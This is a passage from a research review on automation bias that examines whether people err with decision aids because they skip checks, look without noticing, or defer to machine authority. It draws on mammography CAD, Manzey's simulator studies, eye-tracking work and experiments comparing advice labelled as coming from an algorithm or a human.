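*CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008) avoided this problem by using data from the original trial, in which each of the 50 readers had read the same mammograms with and without CAD. The analysis examined how readers had rated individual spots on the images from 45 cancer cases that at least one reader had failed to recall. When CAD marked a harmless spot, readers judged it suspicious 4.9 percentage points more often than without CAD. When CAD failed to mark a cancer correctly, readers judged the cancer suspicious 3.7 points less often. General reluctance cannot explain this pattern, because it would have made readers less suspicious of the harmless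 spots too.

The same readers therefore made both errors, and counting recalls had hidden one of them. Suppose a reader overlooks a woman's cancer, and CAD marks a harmless spot elsewhere in the same breast. If the reader recalls her because of that spot, the decision is wrong about the spot but counts as correct for the patient. About 13.5% of recalls in these cases were based only on harmless spots. The number of such recalls was 196 both with and without CAD, even though CAD changed how readers judged individual spots.

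The effects are small, and because all 45 mammograms contained cancer, the analysis does not show whether false marks led readers to recall healthy women. It still removes the main reason for thinking that CAD causes only omission errors, but it does not show that readers follow false marks and overlook unmarked cancers for the same reason.

### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

Joachim Meyer, who studies warning systems, distinguishes between two ways of following an aid. Compliance means acting when the aid gives a warning, and reliance means taking no action because it gives none. In their 2009 review, Alberdi and colleagues say that too much compliance leads to commission errors and too much reliance leads to omission errors.

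A sensible person might miss many problems but take few wrong actions, or the reverse, because a warning and the absence of one can differ in how informative they are. In the original CAD trial, a third of the mammograms showed cancer. The software left between 7 and 13 of the 60 mammograms in each set unmarked, and only one or two of those showed cancer. So if a mammogram had no marks, the chance of cancer fell from about 33% to around 15%. If it had marks, the chance rose only to about 37%, because CAD also marked most of the normal mammograms. Readers who had learned this would be right to find an unmarked mammogram reassuring and to give a mark little weight.

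All 20 readers who used CAD in the 2004 experiment had taken part in that trial. In their new set, nine of the 27 unmarked mammograms were cancers, so the absence of a mark was much less reassuring than it had been in the trial. The researchers did not tell the readers about the change because they wanted them to behave as they had before. Of the ten readers who later filled in a questionnaire, four thought that CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the trial, and five thought that its marks had become *more* useful because fewer were distracting.

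These readers may have trusted the absence of a mark about as much as their experience justified. If so, one process could explain both why they missed unmarked cancers and why they resisted false marks: they weighted each signal by how reliable it had proved. An experiment in which only one type of error increases is therefore weak evidence for separate causes unless the researchers know what people had learned about each signal. Even then, a formal test would have to check whether a single underlying change could produce both results.

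People's expectations matter in the laboratory too. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, point out that earlier comparisons of wrong and missing advice had not kept people's expectations of the two failures equal. In their simulation of an industrial process, an aid diagnosed faults perfectly for several trials and then failed once without warning, giving one group a wrong diagnosis and another group none. Missing advice slowed people down and made them somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

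Wickens and colleagues attribute the effect of wrong advice to automation bias and the effect of missing advice to complacency, but the same habit could explain both. Someone who has stopped diagnosing faults themselves will copy a wrong diagnosis from the screen. If the screen shows no diagnosis, they have to work it out, which takes longer but gives them a chance of being right. Missing advice also differs from the silent events in Skitka's simulation. A person who expects a diagnosis and doesn't get one can probably tell that something has gone wrong, but an automated monitor that misses a gauge in the red zone stays silent, just as it does when there is nothing to report.

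Some errors are hard to classify. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes automation bias as reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. A doctor who accepts a wrong "normal" has followed wrong advice, which is a commission error, but has also missed a disease because the machine missed it. If the program had left the screen blank, the same mistake would be simply an omission error, even though the doctor's reasoning could be identical.

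Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, nevertheless argue that trusting an AI's silence is a separate problem. In what they call "AI omission trust", clinicians take the absence of an alert as evidence that the patient is safe, whatever they know about how often the system misses things. Karraz and Shahin expect this to grow as clinicians come to trust a system, and to be worse under time pressure, when clinicians can treat silence as a reason to stop looking. They also think it will rarely show up in incident reports, because a report of a missed diagnosis will record what the clinician overlooked but not that the AI missed it too. They present no experiment to test this theory.

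Karraz and Shahin's strongest claim is that measures against automation bias will not help when the AI flags nothing, because the clinician then has no recommendation to question. Skitka's training result fits this claim, though there are doubts about that result. Karraz and Shahin's example is a rule that radiologists must record their own reading before they see what the AI found, and they assume that the rule applies only to X-rays the AI has flagged. But a hospital would have to apply it to every X-ray, including those where the AI finds nothing, because otherwise radiologists could tell from the rule itself that the AI had found something.

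Some trust is also justified when an AI flags nothing. Karraz and Shahin imagine an AI that detects 95% of lung nodules. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 patients have a nodule and that the AI wrongly flags 10% of the others. Of the patients it doesn't flag, 855 will have no nodule and two or three will have one, so the chance of a nodule among them is about 0.3%, compared with 5% among all patients. A radiologist who looks less closely at those X-rays may be using time well.

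Under their definition, this would be a bias only if people ignored how often the system misses things. Researchers could test that by giving radiologists the same X-rays, all without AI alerts, and telling some of them that the AI misses 5% of nodules and others that it misses 30%. If both groups understood the figure and still searched equally briefly, they would be taking the same reassurance from the lack of an alert whatever the miss rate. Adding false alerts, with equally clear information about how often alerts are wrong, would show whether the same radiologists also ignore the error rate when the AI does give an alert.

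## Whether people fail to check, check without noticing, or notice and disregard

The pharmacist who approves the wrong dose may never have opened the morning's blood test, may have opened it without taking in the result, or may have understood the result and approved 500 mg anyway. Not opening the test fits the effort, attention and responsibility explanations. Opening it without taking in the result fits the attention explanation best, and disregarding the result fits the authority explanation.

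Error rates alone cannot distinguish these three possibilities. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants followed an aid's recommended manoeuvre 75.3% of the time when it was right and 56.6% of the time when it was wrong. The drop shows that people sometimes noticed the error, but it does not explain why they followed the wrong advice the rest of the time. To find out, researchers have either shown people the contradicting evidence directly, so that they don't have to search for it, or recorded which evidence they look at.

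### Computer and gauges side by side

In three studies, Skitka gave people the evidence in written scenarios instead of using a flight simulator. In one study, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine airliner when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The flight computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning that engine off, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Turning off the wrong engine could leave the plane unable to reach an airport.

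Each student chose an engine in 18 versions of this story. The versions differed in how often the computer was right (50%, 80% or 90%), how often the gauges were right (the same three levels) and whether the nearest airport was close or far. Before choosing, the students had to say what the computer and the gauges each recommended, so nobody could overlook the gauges. Skitka scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. Each source was the more reliable one equally often, so a student with no preference for either would average zero.

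In the other scenarios, the computer and gauges gave conflicting information about a car's oil pressure or about whether a nuclear power plant's reactor was overheating. The last column of the table converts the averages into percentages and gives the range of true values compatible with each result.

| Scenario | Students | Mean choice (−1 gauges, +1 computer) | Standard deviation | Choices that followed the computer (95% interval) |
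|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 70 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 46–55% |
| Car | 69 | −0.01 | 0.51 | 43–56% |
| Nuclear plant | 61 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 44–60% |

The students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. When the two were equally reliable in the airplane scenario, the students leaned slightly toward the computer, but the difference could have been due to chance. If a computer's conflicting advice made people discount gauges, all three averages should have been clearly above zero. Skitka concluded that people in the flight simulations had made commission errors because they did not check the gauges. Skitka found this encouraging because a designer can make gauges more prominent but would struggle to change how people weigh what they read.

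An average of zero can result from people with opposite preferences. In the airplane scenario, the students' individual averages clustered around −0.33 and +0.33. Skitka takes this as a sign that some people systematically favour gauges and others computers, but a preference that only decides ties would produce the same two peaks. The computer was more reliable in six of the 18 versions, the gauges in six, and the two were equally reliable in six. A student who always followed the more reliable source and chose the computer in every tie would score (6 − 6 + 6) / 18 = 0.33, while one who chose the gauges in every tie would score −0.33. Neither would have made a mistake, because both choices are equally good in a tie.

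Personality explained little of the variation in whether people followed the computer. In each scenario, only one trait was related to following it: closed-mindedness for the airplane, intolerance of ambiguity for the car and a preference for order for the power plant, with correlations of 0.26 or 0.27. All three traits come from a questionnaire about how much people want a quick, definite answer, so that desire may play a part. But Skitka tested about ten traits in each study, and none was related to following the computer in more than one scenario.

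### The preference for acting

The car and power plant scenarios tested whether people make commission errors because they prefer to act when unsure, regardless of who or what recommends the action. This preference could explain why students followed the automated monitor in the flight simulations, since it always recommended doing something, while the gauges it contradicted often indicated that no action was needed.

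Half the students in the car scenario therefore had a computer that recommended stopping and gauges that showed no problem, and the other half had the reverse. The power plant scenario had the same two arrangements. Students tended to follow the source that recommended action. In the power plant scenario, the average was 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did, so students chose to shut the reactor down a little more than two-thirds of the time in both cases. In the airplane scenario, this preference could not favor either source because both recommended turning off an engine.

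Skitka calls the preference a bias because it led some students to act on the less reliable source. But reliability is not the only thing that matters when one mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose a computer that is right 80% of the time reports overheating, and gauges that are right 90% of the time show nothing wrong. If overheating was as likely as not beforehand and the two sources err independently, then:

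- odds of overheating = (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.1 / 0.9) ≈ 0.44
- probability of overheating = 0.44 / 1.44 ≈ 31%

Losing electricity for a few hours is better than a 31% chance of a radiation leak. Real reactors overheat far less often than this calculation assumes, but the students had no information about that. They also considered the consequences of each mistake. They were more inclined to shut the reactor down when leaving it running could release radiation, and they no longer preferred to stop the car when stopping would strand them in a dangerous part of town. Much of the "action bias" could therefore be ordinary caution.

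The same caution could explain some commission errors in the flight simulator. Students may have followed the monitor without believing it because they thought an unnecessary button press did less harm than a missed event. Skitka suggests testing this preference for action in a simulator, which would need a monitor that sometimes wrongly recommends doing nothing.

### What the scenarios leave out

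Stating the reliabilities may have removed the deference that Skitka was looking for. Under the authority account, people overestimate the machine, but a student who has just read that the computer is right 50% of the time can hardly do that. Answering 18 versions of one story that differ in little but the percentages also encourages people to compare percentages. The scenarios therefore show that people don't prefer a computer to gauges they know are equally good, but provide little evidence about people who have to judge for themselves how reliable each one is.

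The flight simulator results weaken this objection, because the students followed most of the false directives without overrating the monitor. Something else about the simulator must explain those errors. The students had to control a joystick, respond within seconds and look at the gauges for themselves.

Skitka made sure that everyone in the scenarios understood the gauge readings, which ruled out both not looking and looking without noticing. If errors disappear when both are impossible, either could have caused the students' errors in the simulator, so the scenarios do not show that the students failed to look. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know what each person looked at before following the aid.

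### A simulator that records every reading

Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues in Berlin built such a record into a simulation called AutoCAMS, in which the participant looks after the life-support system of a space capsule. The system normally regulates oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity automatically. When something fails, such as a valve that leaks or sticks open, an alarm comes on and an aid called AFIRA names the fault. The participant then orders a repair. If the repair is wrong, the alarm stays on and the participant has to keep the system stable by hand.

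Participants can check AFIRA's diagnosis against tank levels, flow meters and history graphs, but these are hidden. Clicking on one displays it for ten seconds, and the computer logs the click. The researchers worked out in advance which readings are needed to check each diagnosis. An easy fault takes two readings, a harder one takes three or four, and the hardest takes two readings and two adjustments to the system to see how it responds. The experiment therefore has a standard for how much checking is enough, which Moray and Inagaki had found missing from earlier research on complacency. Participants also have to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears, so they cannot give AFIRA their full attention.

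In two earlier experiments with this task, led by Bahner in 2008, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in one and 75% in the other. Most of them had not opened all the readings needed to check it, which agreed with Skitka's conclusion.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students for a day to diagnose every fault by hand. Then 14 of them worked without an aid, and 42 worked with one of three versions of AFIRA, an automated aid that diagnosed faults. The versions differed in how much of the repair they carried out. The researchers warned the students using AFIRA that it was not perfect and told them to check each diagnosis. After 18 correct diagnoses, AFIRA named the wrong fault. Eighteen of the 42 students (43%) followed it, and the version they used made no significant difference. The fault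 was not hard to diagnose by hand, since only one of the 14 students without an aid got it wrong.

Eleven of the 18 students who followed AFIRA's wrong advice had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Throughout the experiment, students with an aid opened more than 90% of the necessary readings. They gradually stopped opening others that were useful but not necessary, which was a reasonable way to save effort. As the faults became harder to verify, their checks fell from 97.6% of the necessary steps to 91.1%, and the students with the most automated aid tended to skip the extra adjustments. The effort account fits that pattern, but it cannot explain errors by people who completed the check.

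The log also recorded how long students spent on each reading. Those who rejected the wrong diagnosis slowed down sharply when the readings failed to match it. Those who accepted it spent the same time per reading as they had when AFIRA was right. Manzey and colleagues argue that these students looked at the readings without noticing the contradiction, because noticing it would have made them pause. The timing makes this explanation more likely but does not establish it, because the comparison did not separate the 11 students who made a complete check from the seven who did not, and a student who trusted AFIRA completely might notice a contradiction and dismiss it without pausing.

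### Asking people what they saw

In a second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis. They then asked the student which diagnosis AFIRA had given, which readings the student had opened, and how the critical readings related to one another. Of 88 students, 11 followed the wrong diagnosis.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
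| Students with an aid | 42 | 88 |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | 18 | 11 |
| Followed it after an incomplete check | 7 | 6 |
| Followed it after a complete check | 11 | 5 |
| Could not correctly report what they had seen | not asked | 4 of the 5 |
| Knew that the readings contradicted the aid | not asked | 1 of the 5 |

Three of the four students who gave a wrong report said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, which would have fitted AFIRA's diagnosis. It had been much lower. The fourth could not recall how two readings compared, although the log showed he had opened both. The one student who knew about the contradiction could not clearly explain why he had followed the aid.

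Discounting appears to be the rarest of the three routes, at least in this task, but one case in 11 is compatible with a true share anywhere from almost nothing to about 40%. The evidence for looking without seeing rests on only four cases, but a comparison group strengthens it. Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four could not recall all the necessary readings they had opened, compared with four of the five who accepted it after opening those readings. Chance would very rarely produce such a difference.

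However, the difference in memory could result from noticing the contradiction. A student who spots an abnormal flow will look at it for longer, think about it and remember it. A student who accepts the diagnosis may later infer the flow from the fault AFIRA named. Asking students straight away limits forgetting, but it cannot prevent this inference, because they already know the diagnosis and have acted on it.

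Airline pilots have made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alert system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs that would accompany a real fire. None of these signs appeared, but nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports that pilots later remembered supporting signs of fire that had never appeared.

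The pilots may have misperceived their instruments at the time because they expected a fire, or they may have filled in the missing signs later, when they explained their decision. If they filled them in later, some of Manzey's students may have done the same. A student who saw the low nitrogen flow, followed AFIRA anyway and then remembered a normal flow would count as having looked without seeing, although he had discounted the evidence. So between one and five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis could have discounted the evidence. The other six had not opened enough readings to be certain that AFIRA was wrong.

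Self-reports can also understate what people saw. *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* describes experiments in which people who said they had noticed nothing unusual did better than chance when they had to say whether an object had appeared on the left or the right. Some of them had evidently seen something but were not confident enough to report it. This problem probably affects Manzey's results less, because three of the four students confidently reported a specific wrong value. A better test might offer the students a choice between two flow readings and ask how sure they were. Asking before the decision would avoid reconstruction, but the question could prompt them to look again.

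### What looking without seeing implies

The idea that people follow an aid to save effort does not easily explain the students who completed their checks but still missed the contradiction, because they had already done the clicking. Manzey and colleagues conclude that these students kept up the routine they had learned in training but no longer gave it their attention. They note that researchers have observed something similar in pilots. In one simulator study, pilots looked at the indicator that displayed the autopilot's mode and still acted as if the autopilot were in another mode.

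Still, the effort account can be extended to cover these cases. Clicking on a dial is easy, but working out whether its value fits a diagnosis takes thought, and a student who had promised to check every diagnosis could click without doing that thinking. The researchers could test effort against attention by removing the two side tasks. A student who missed the error because their attention was on the carbon dioxide log should then catch it, but one who was avoiding mental work would have no more reason than before to think about the readings.

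Expectation may also play a part. By the time AFIRA failed in the first experiment, the students had seen the readings agree with it 18 times in a row. Manzey and colleagues doubt that the students interpreted the readings to fit the diagnosis, because the students were well trained and the contradiction was unmistakable. But three students misremembered the flow as the value the diagnosis implied, which is the kind of mistake expectation produces.

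Whatever the cause, checking readings without taking them in is hard to defend as rational reliance. Someone who decides that a reliable aid needs no checking at least saves time, whereas someone who opens every reading and learns nothing uses most of that time and is no better protected against the aid's errors. The exception is someone who checks only to satisfy a supervisor or an experimenter.

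Discounting may be more common where the evidence is less clear. A nitrogen flow is either normal or low, and Manzey's students had passed a test on what each value meant. A faint shadow on a mammogram is open to interpretation, so a doctor who sees it can reasonably wonder whether the computer was right not to mark it. Aviation Today suggests that even pilots who follow a false message may doubt themselves more than they trust the computer. A pilot who has not followed events closely may find it easier to believe that he has missed something than that the system has failed. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, when radiology residents kept a rating but became more or less confident in it, the main reason was that they trusted the AI over their own first judgment.

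### The effect of seeing the aid fail

Half of the 88 students in Manzey's second experiment had seen AFIRA give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave another wrong diagnosis at the end, two of these 44 students followed it (4.5%), compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail (20.4%). The difference would not have been statistically significant if one more student who had seen a failure had followed the wrong diagnosis, but Bahner's earlier work found the same effect.

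The same data count against the idea that complacency builds up with every success. Among the students who had never seen AFIRA fail, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, but only three of 22 did so after 20. The difference could easily be chance, but a gradual build-up would have produced the opposite pattern. After a failure, trust recovered slowly, over about 20 correct diagnoses, but students did not check less as their trust returned. Over the whole session, those who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, and the others opened 92.0%.

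The gap in checking is small compared with the fourfold gap in errors. The early failure may also have made students read more attentively, which click logs don't measure. Or the average of 92% may include a few students who checked very little and made most of the errors.

All the explanations predict that people would rely less on the aid after seeing it fail, so this effect does not favour any one of them. A failure would make checking seem more worthwhile to someone saving effort, draw attention back to the readings and damage the aid's authority. It should also change the behaviour of a rational person, who has learned that the aid is less reliable than it seemed. All the students had heard that AFIRA could be wrong, however, so the warning evidently had less effect than seeing a failure.

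### Where radiologists look

Eye trackers could answer the same question without relying on memory. Since long before AI, researchers have used them to divide missed findings on medical images into three types, which *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* explains. In a search error, the reader never looks at the abnormality. In a recognition error, the reader looks at it only briefly. In a decision error, the reader looks at it long enough to recognise it but does not report it.

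Kundel and Nodine applied this to radiologists searching chest X-rays for lung nodules. They classed a miss as a recognition error if the radiologist looked at the nodule for less than 600 milliseconds, and as a decision error if they looked for longer. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, about 30% of the errors were failures of search, 25% of recognition and 45% of decision. These radiologists had no aid to defer to, so a decision error is not the same as discounting, and may only mean that the reader judged a cancer to be harmless. But the same method could test why readers miss tumours that an AI fails to flag. If readers search less when the AI flags nothing, search errors should rise, whereas if they see the tumour and defer to the AI, decision errors should rise instead.

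The 600-millisecond cut-off is crude. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* points out that some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, so a single cut-off will misclassify some errors. The proportion of each type of error also depends on the task. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports that decision errors are much less common when radiologists look for lung cancer on CT scans than on chest X-rays, and that in one form of virtual colonoscopy almost no errors come from a failure to search. A result from one kind of image may therefore not hold for another, and any test needs a baseline in which people read the same images without the aid.

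Taib and colleagues' study of ten breast-screening readers has such a baseline, but the unaided round always came first. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes their interpretation that readers missed the cancers the AI failed to mark because they searched with less effort. But the change in gaze was very small, less than one fixation in a 25-second reading. It could explain the large fall in sensitivity only if the lost fixations were often the ones that would have landed on the cancer.

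Taib and colleagues also emphasise that gaze changed only when the AI was wrong. Readers did not know when it was wrong, so they could have responded only to what was on the screen. The screen shows no AI mark for either a cancer the AI missed or a normal mammogram it correctly left unmarked, so a reader who relaxes when nothing is marked should relax for both. The set included only six such normal mammograms, too few to reveal a small change.

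On normal mammograms with false marks, fixations were slightly shorter with AI, at 0.54 seconds compared with 0.56 without it. The researchers describe this as a quicker, more superficial review of the marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* attributes the shorter fixations to the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract attributes them to the false marks. False alarms on these images sometimes fell sharply with AI. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on one normal mammogram without AI, but only two did when the AI had marked it in three places.

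Two other eye-tracking studies found that AI draws readers' gaze toward what it marks, but their findings differ on how readers view the rest of the image. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI spent more time on suspicious areas of mammograms and less on the rest of the breast. Hall (2025) reports that 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, and that their overall accuracy improved with no change in reading time. The researchers call this a more efficient search, but it would also be risky whenever the cancer was in a part of the breast that the AI left unmarked.

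Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, found the opposite with chest X-rays. Three radiologists read 180 images with boxes that supposedly came from an AI, then again without boxes at least two weeks later. With boxes, they found the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner, looked at it for 1.3 seconds longer, and their gaze covered about ten percentage points more of the lungs. The round with boxes always came first, so the radiologists may have looked less in the second round because they had become quicker or more bored. The gaze analysis also included only images with a correct box, so it does not show where the radiologists looked when the box was wrong.

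On the other images, the average hides large differences between the three radiologists. Of 12 X-rays with a lesion that the aid did not box, one radiologist judged eight correctly without the aid but only two with it. The other two did slightly better with it. The same radiologist judged seven of 12 healthy X-rays correctly without boxes, but only two when a box marked a harmless spot. This radiologist also read the fastest of the three, with a median of about five seconds per image on the correctly marked X-rays, and looked at the least of the lungs. That fits a failure to check. But this radiologist read even faster, and looked at even less of the lungs, in the round without boxes, so the aid probably did not cause the hasty reading. The radiologist was already in a hurry and may have copied the aid's answers.

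## Whether identical advice is followed more when it comes from a machine

Of the five explanations, only the authority account predicts that people will follow the same advice more when they think a machine produced it. To test this, researchers show all participants the same advice and randomly assign them to be told it came from a computer or from a person.

An experiment on overreliance has to include some wrong advice. If all the advice is good, the people who follow the machine most are also the most accurate, and the experiment cannot show overreliance. It also helps to give one group the advice without naming its source. Otherwise, if people follow the computer more than the colleague, researchers cannot tell whether the label "computer" made the advice more convincing or "colleague" made it less so. A group with no advice would show how many errors people make on their own. Few experiments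 include all of these groups.

### Expert systems in the 1990s

Some of the older evidence concerns expert systems, programs that applied rules written by specialists. In *Persuasiveness of expert systems* (1998), 84 people thought that expert systems were more objective and rational than human advisers who gave the same arguments. The authority account depends on this belief, but a general belief about machines does not show that anyone followed wrong advice from one.

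In Dijkstra's *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice* (1999), 71 people received wrong advice from an expert system. Of these, 36 agreed with it every time and 35 disagreed at least once. Those who always agreed reported less mental effort, remembered less afterwards and thought the cases were easier. Dijkstra concluded that they had hardly studied the advice and just trusted the system.

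This conclusion combines the effort account, in which people don't study the advice, with the authority account, in which they trust the system. The results are better evidence for effort. Dijkstra compared people who always agreed with the advice to people who sometimes didn't, but did not compare a machine's advice with a person's, so the same 36 people might have skimmed a colleague's advice just as quickly.

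### Estimates and forecasts

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, varied whether advice was labelled as coming from people or from an algorithm. Participants made an estimate, saw the advice and estimated again. In most of the experiments, the advice was an average of other people's guesses, and both labels were truthful because averaging is a simple algorithm. The table shows the average weight participants gave the advice, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it).

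| Task | Participants | Weight when labelled "algorithm" | Weight when labelled as human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecast songs' positions in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict whether someone will find a stranger attractive | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Guess the weight again, with "another participant" as the human | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

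In every task, even the one about romantic attraction, people gave the same advice 0.12 to 0.16 more weight when it was labeled as coming from a machine. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

This result supports the authority account's prediction about labels, but it does not show overreliance. In the photograph task the advice was 163 pounds and the true weight was 164, so the people who moved furthest toward the advice became the most accurate. Both groups gave the advice too little weight, given that it was the average of several hundred guesses.

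In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) tested wrong advice as well as correct advice. In three experiments with 1,500 people, participants guessed how many people were in a photograph of a crowd. They then saw a number labeled as either the estimate of an algorithm trained on 5,000 pictures or the average guess of 5,000 people. When the advice was always correct and each participant saw only one label, the algorithm label added about 0.11 to the weight participants gave the advice on easy photographs and another 0.04 on hard ones. When each participant saw both labels, the algorithm label had a clear advantage only on hard photographs.

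In the third experiment, half of the advice was double the true number. This bad advice received 0.11 less weight than good advice when participants thought it came from the crowd, and over 0.14 less when they thought it came from the algorithm. The extra penalty for the algorithm, about 0.035, was smaller than the extra weight its advice generally received, which was about 0.06 on easy photographs and 0.10 on hard ones. Bad advice therefore probably still influenced people more when they thought it came from the algorithm, though Bogert and colleagues do not report a separate test of this.

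The effect is small. If someone first guesses 150 people and then sees advice of 400, putting an extra weight of 0.05 on the advice moves the final answer by about 12 people. Most of the error comes from giving such bad advice any weight, which people did under both labels.

### Physicians and public officials

Medical professionals did not clearly favour advice labelled as coming from an AI. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read X-rays but have less training in doing so. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half the participants read that it came from an AI and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

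Both groups of physicians did much worse when the advice was wrong. On the two cases with wrong advice, 28% of the radiologists got both diagnoses wrong and 28% got both right. Among the other physicians, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. Whether the advice was labeled as coming from a machine or a person made no significant difference to accuracy in either group.

That does not show that the two labels had the same effect. Each physician saw only two wrong suggestions, so the estimates for radiologists are too imprecise to rule out one label producing about twice the odds of a correct diagnosis as the other. There was also no group without advice, so hard X-rays, rather than the suggestions, may have caused some of the errors.

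Public-sector decisions show a similar pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher, and attributed it to either an algorithm or a human expert. The prediction was no more persuasive when attributed to the algorithm. They later repeated the comparison with Dutch civil servants and again found no sign of a preference for the algorithm's advice.

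Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's second study also varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, describe this as selective adherence to algorithmic advice. But there was again no significant difference between the algorithm and the human expert, so people seem to have accepted advice that matched a stereotype, whatever its source.

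A follow-up to the X-ray experiment did find an effect of the label. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, tested 222 physicians and gave some of them an annotation marking the problem on the image. Without the annotation, the odds of a correct diagnosis were about twice as high under the AI label. With it, they were only about 1.2 times as high, though the difference between these ratios could be due to chance. Perhaps physicians relied less on the adviser's reputation when they could see what the advice was based on. All the advice was correct, so the experiment cannot show whether the AI label would also have led physicians to follow wrong advice more often.

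### Ratings, choices and behaviour

Researchers measure the effect of a label in three main ways, which often give different results. They ask people how good or trustworthy the advice is, let people choose an adviser, or observe whether people follow the advice, including when it is wrong.

In the 2021 X-ray experiment, radiologists rated advice about half a point lower when they thought it came from an AI, but they did not follow it significantly less. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect a diagnosis, or that the ratings did not reflect what the radiologists thought. Radiologists also rated wrong advice a full point lower than correct advice, so many evidently had some doubts about the wrong advice but followed it anyway.

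The 2023 experiment had the opposite mismatch, since the label affected how accurate physicians' diagnoses were but barely affected how they rated the advice. According to the abstract, physicians rated the AI's advice higher, but the difference in the reported analysis is only 0.03 points on a seven-point scale.

In experiments by Logg and colleagues, participants usually chose the machine's advice over a person's. Three-quarters of those who could choose between advice from an algorithm and advice from another participant picked the algorithm. In a different task, ranking US states by air traffic, 88% let an algorithm's estimate rather than another participant's determine their bonus, and 66% preferred the algorithm's estimate to their own. By contrast, in experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, 81% of students chose their own answers over a far more accurate computer's. Those students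 had already done the work and could feel attached to their answers, whereas Logg's participants chose before anyone had made an estimate.

People can also choose an adviser for reasons other than trust in its accuracy, so choosing an algorithm doesn't necessarily mean believing its recommendations. In *Worse Than Human?* (2022), people choosing between a human and an algorithmic decision-maker were even more sensitive to the costs and benefits of each than to their relative accuracy. They also tended to stay with the default.

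Studies of medical advice mostly measure opinions. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments in which 2,280 people read about patients receiving medical advice. Everyone saw the same advice, labelled as coming from an AI, a physician, or a physician using AI. With either label that mentioned AI, participants rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and said they would be less willing to follow it. The experiments give little reason to think that the public defers to medical AI. However, participants read about other people's problems and did not have to act on the advice, and the radiologists' results show that people can rate AI advice lower and still follow it.

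Landrum (2026) tentatively concludes that the label may matter less to trust in health advice than how the message is written and who reads it.

The most recent of these experiments, reported in *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), found a large effect in the human's favour. In it, 505 Americans rated the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that something must be right because people have always done it. Each participant saw one of four labels or no label.

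| Label | Participants | Rated logic of comments with a fallacy (1–5) | Trust in the commenter (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 103 | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 100 | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 101 | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 103 | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| None | 98 | 2.40 | 2.83 |

People who saw the AI label gave about the same ratings as people who saw no label, so the human label changed people's judgment. Comparing only the human and AI labels might have suggested instead that the word "AI" made people suspicious. It is unclear, though, who the unlabelled group thought had written the comments. If many of them guessed that it was an AI, that would explain why their ratings resembled those of the AI group.

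The human label raised ratings only for comments that contained a fallacy. Participants rated the other comments about 3.8 whatever the label, so people who saw the human label were worse at telling good arguments from bad ones. The two groups shown a mainly human author also finished sooner, in about 25 minutes on average compared with about 28 for the other three. That is around six seconds less per comment if all the difference arose during the ratings. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people relied more on mental shortcuts when the label reassured them. If so, the label's effect on trust and the wish to save effort are not rival explanations, because people scrutinise a source less when they trust it.

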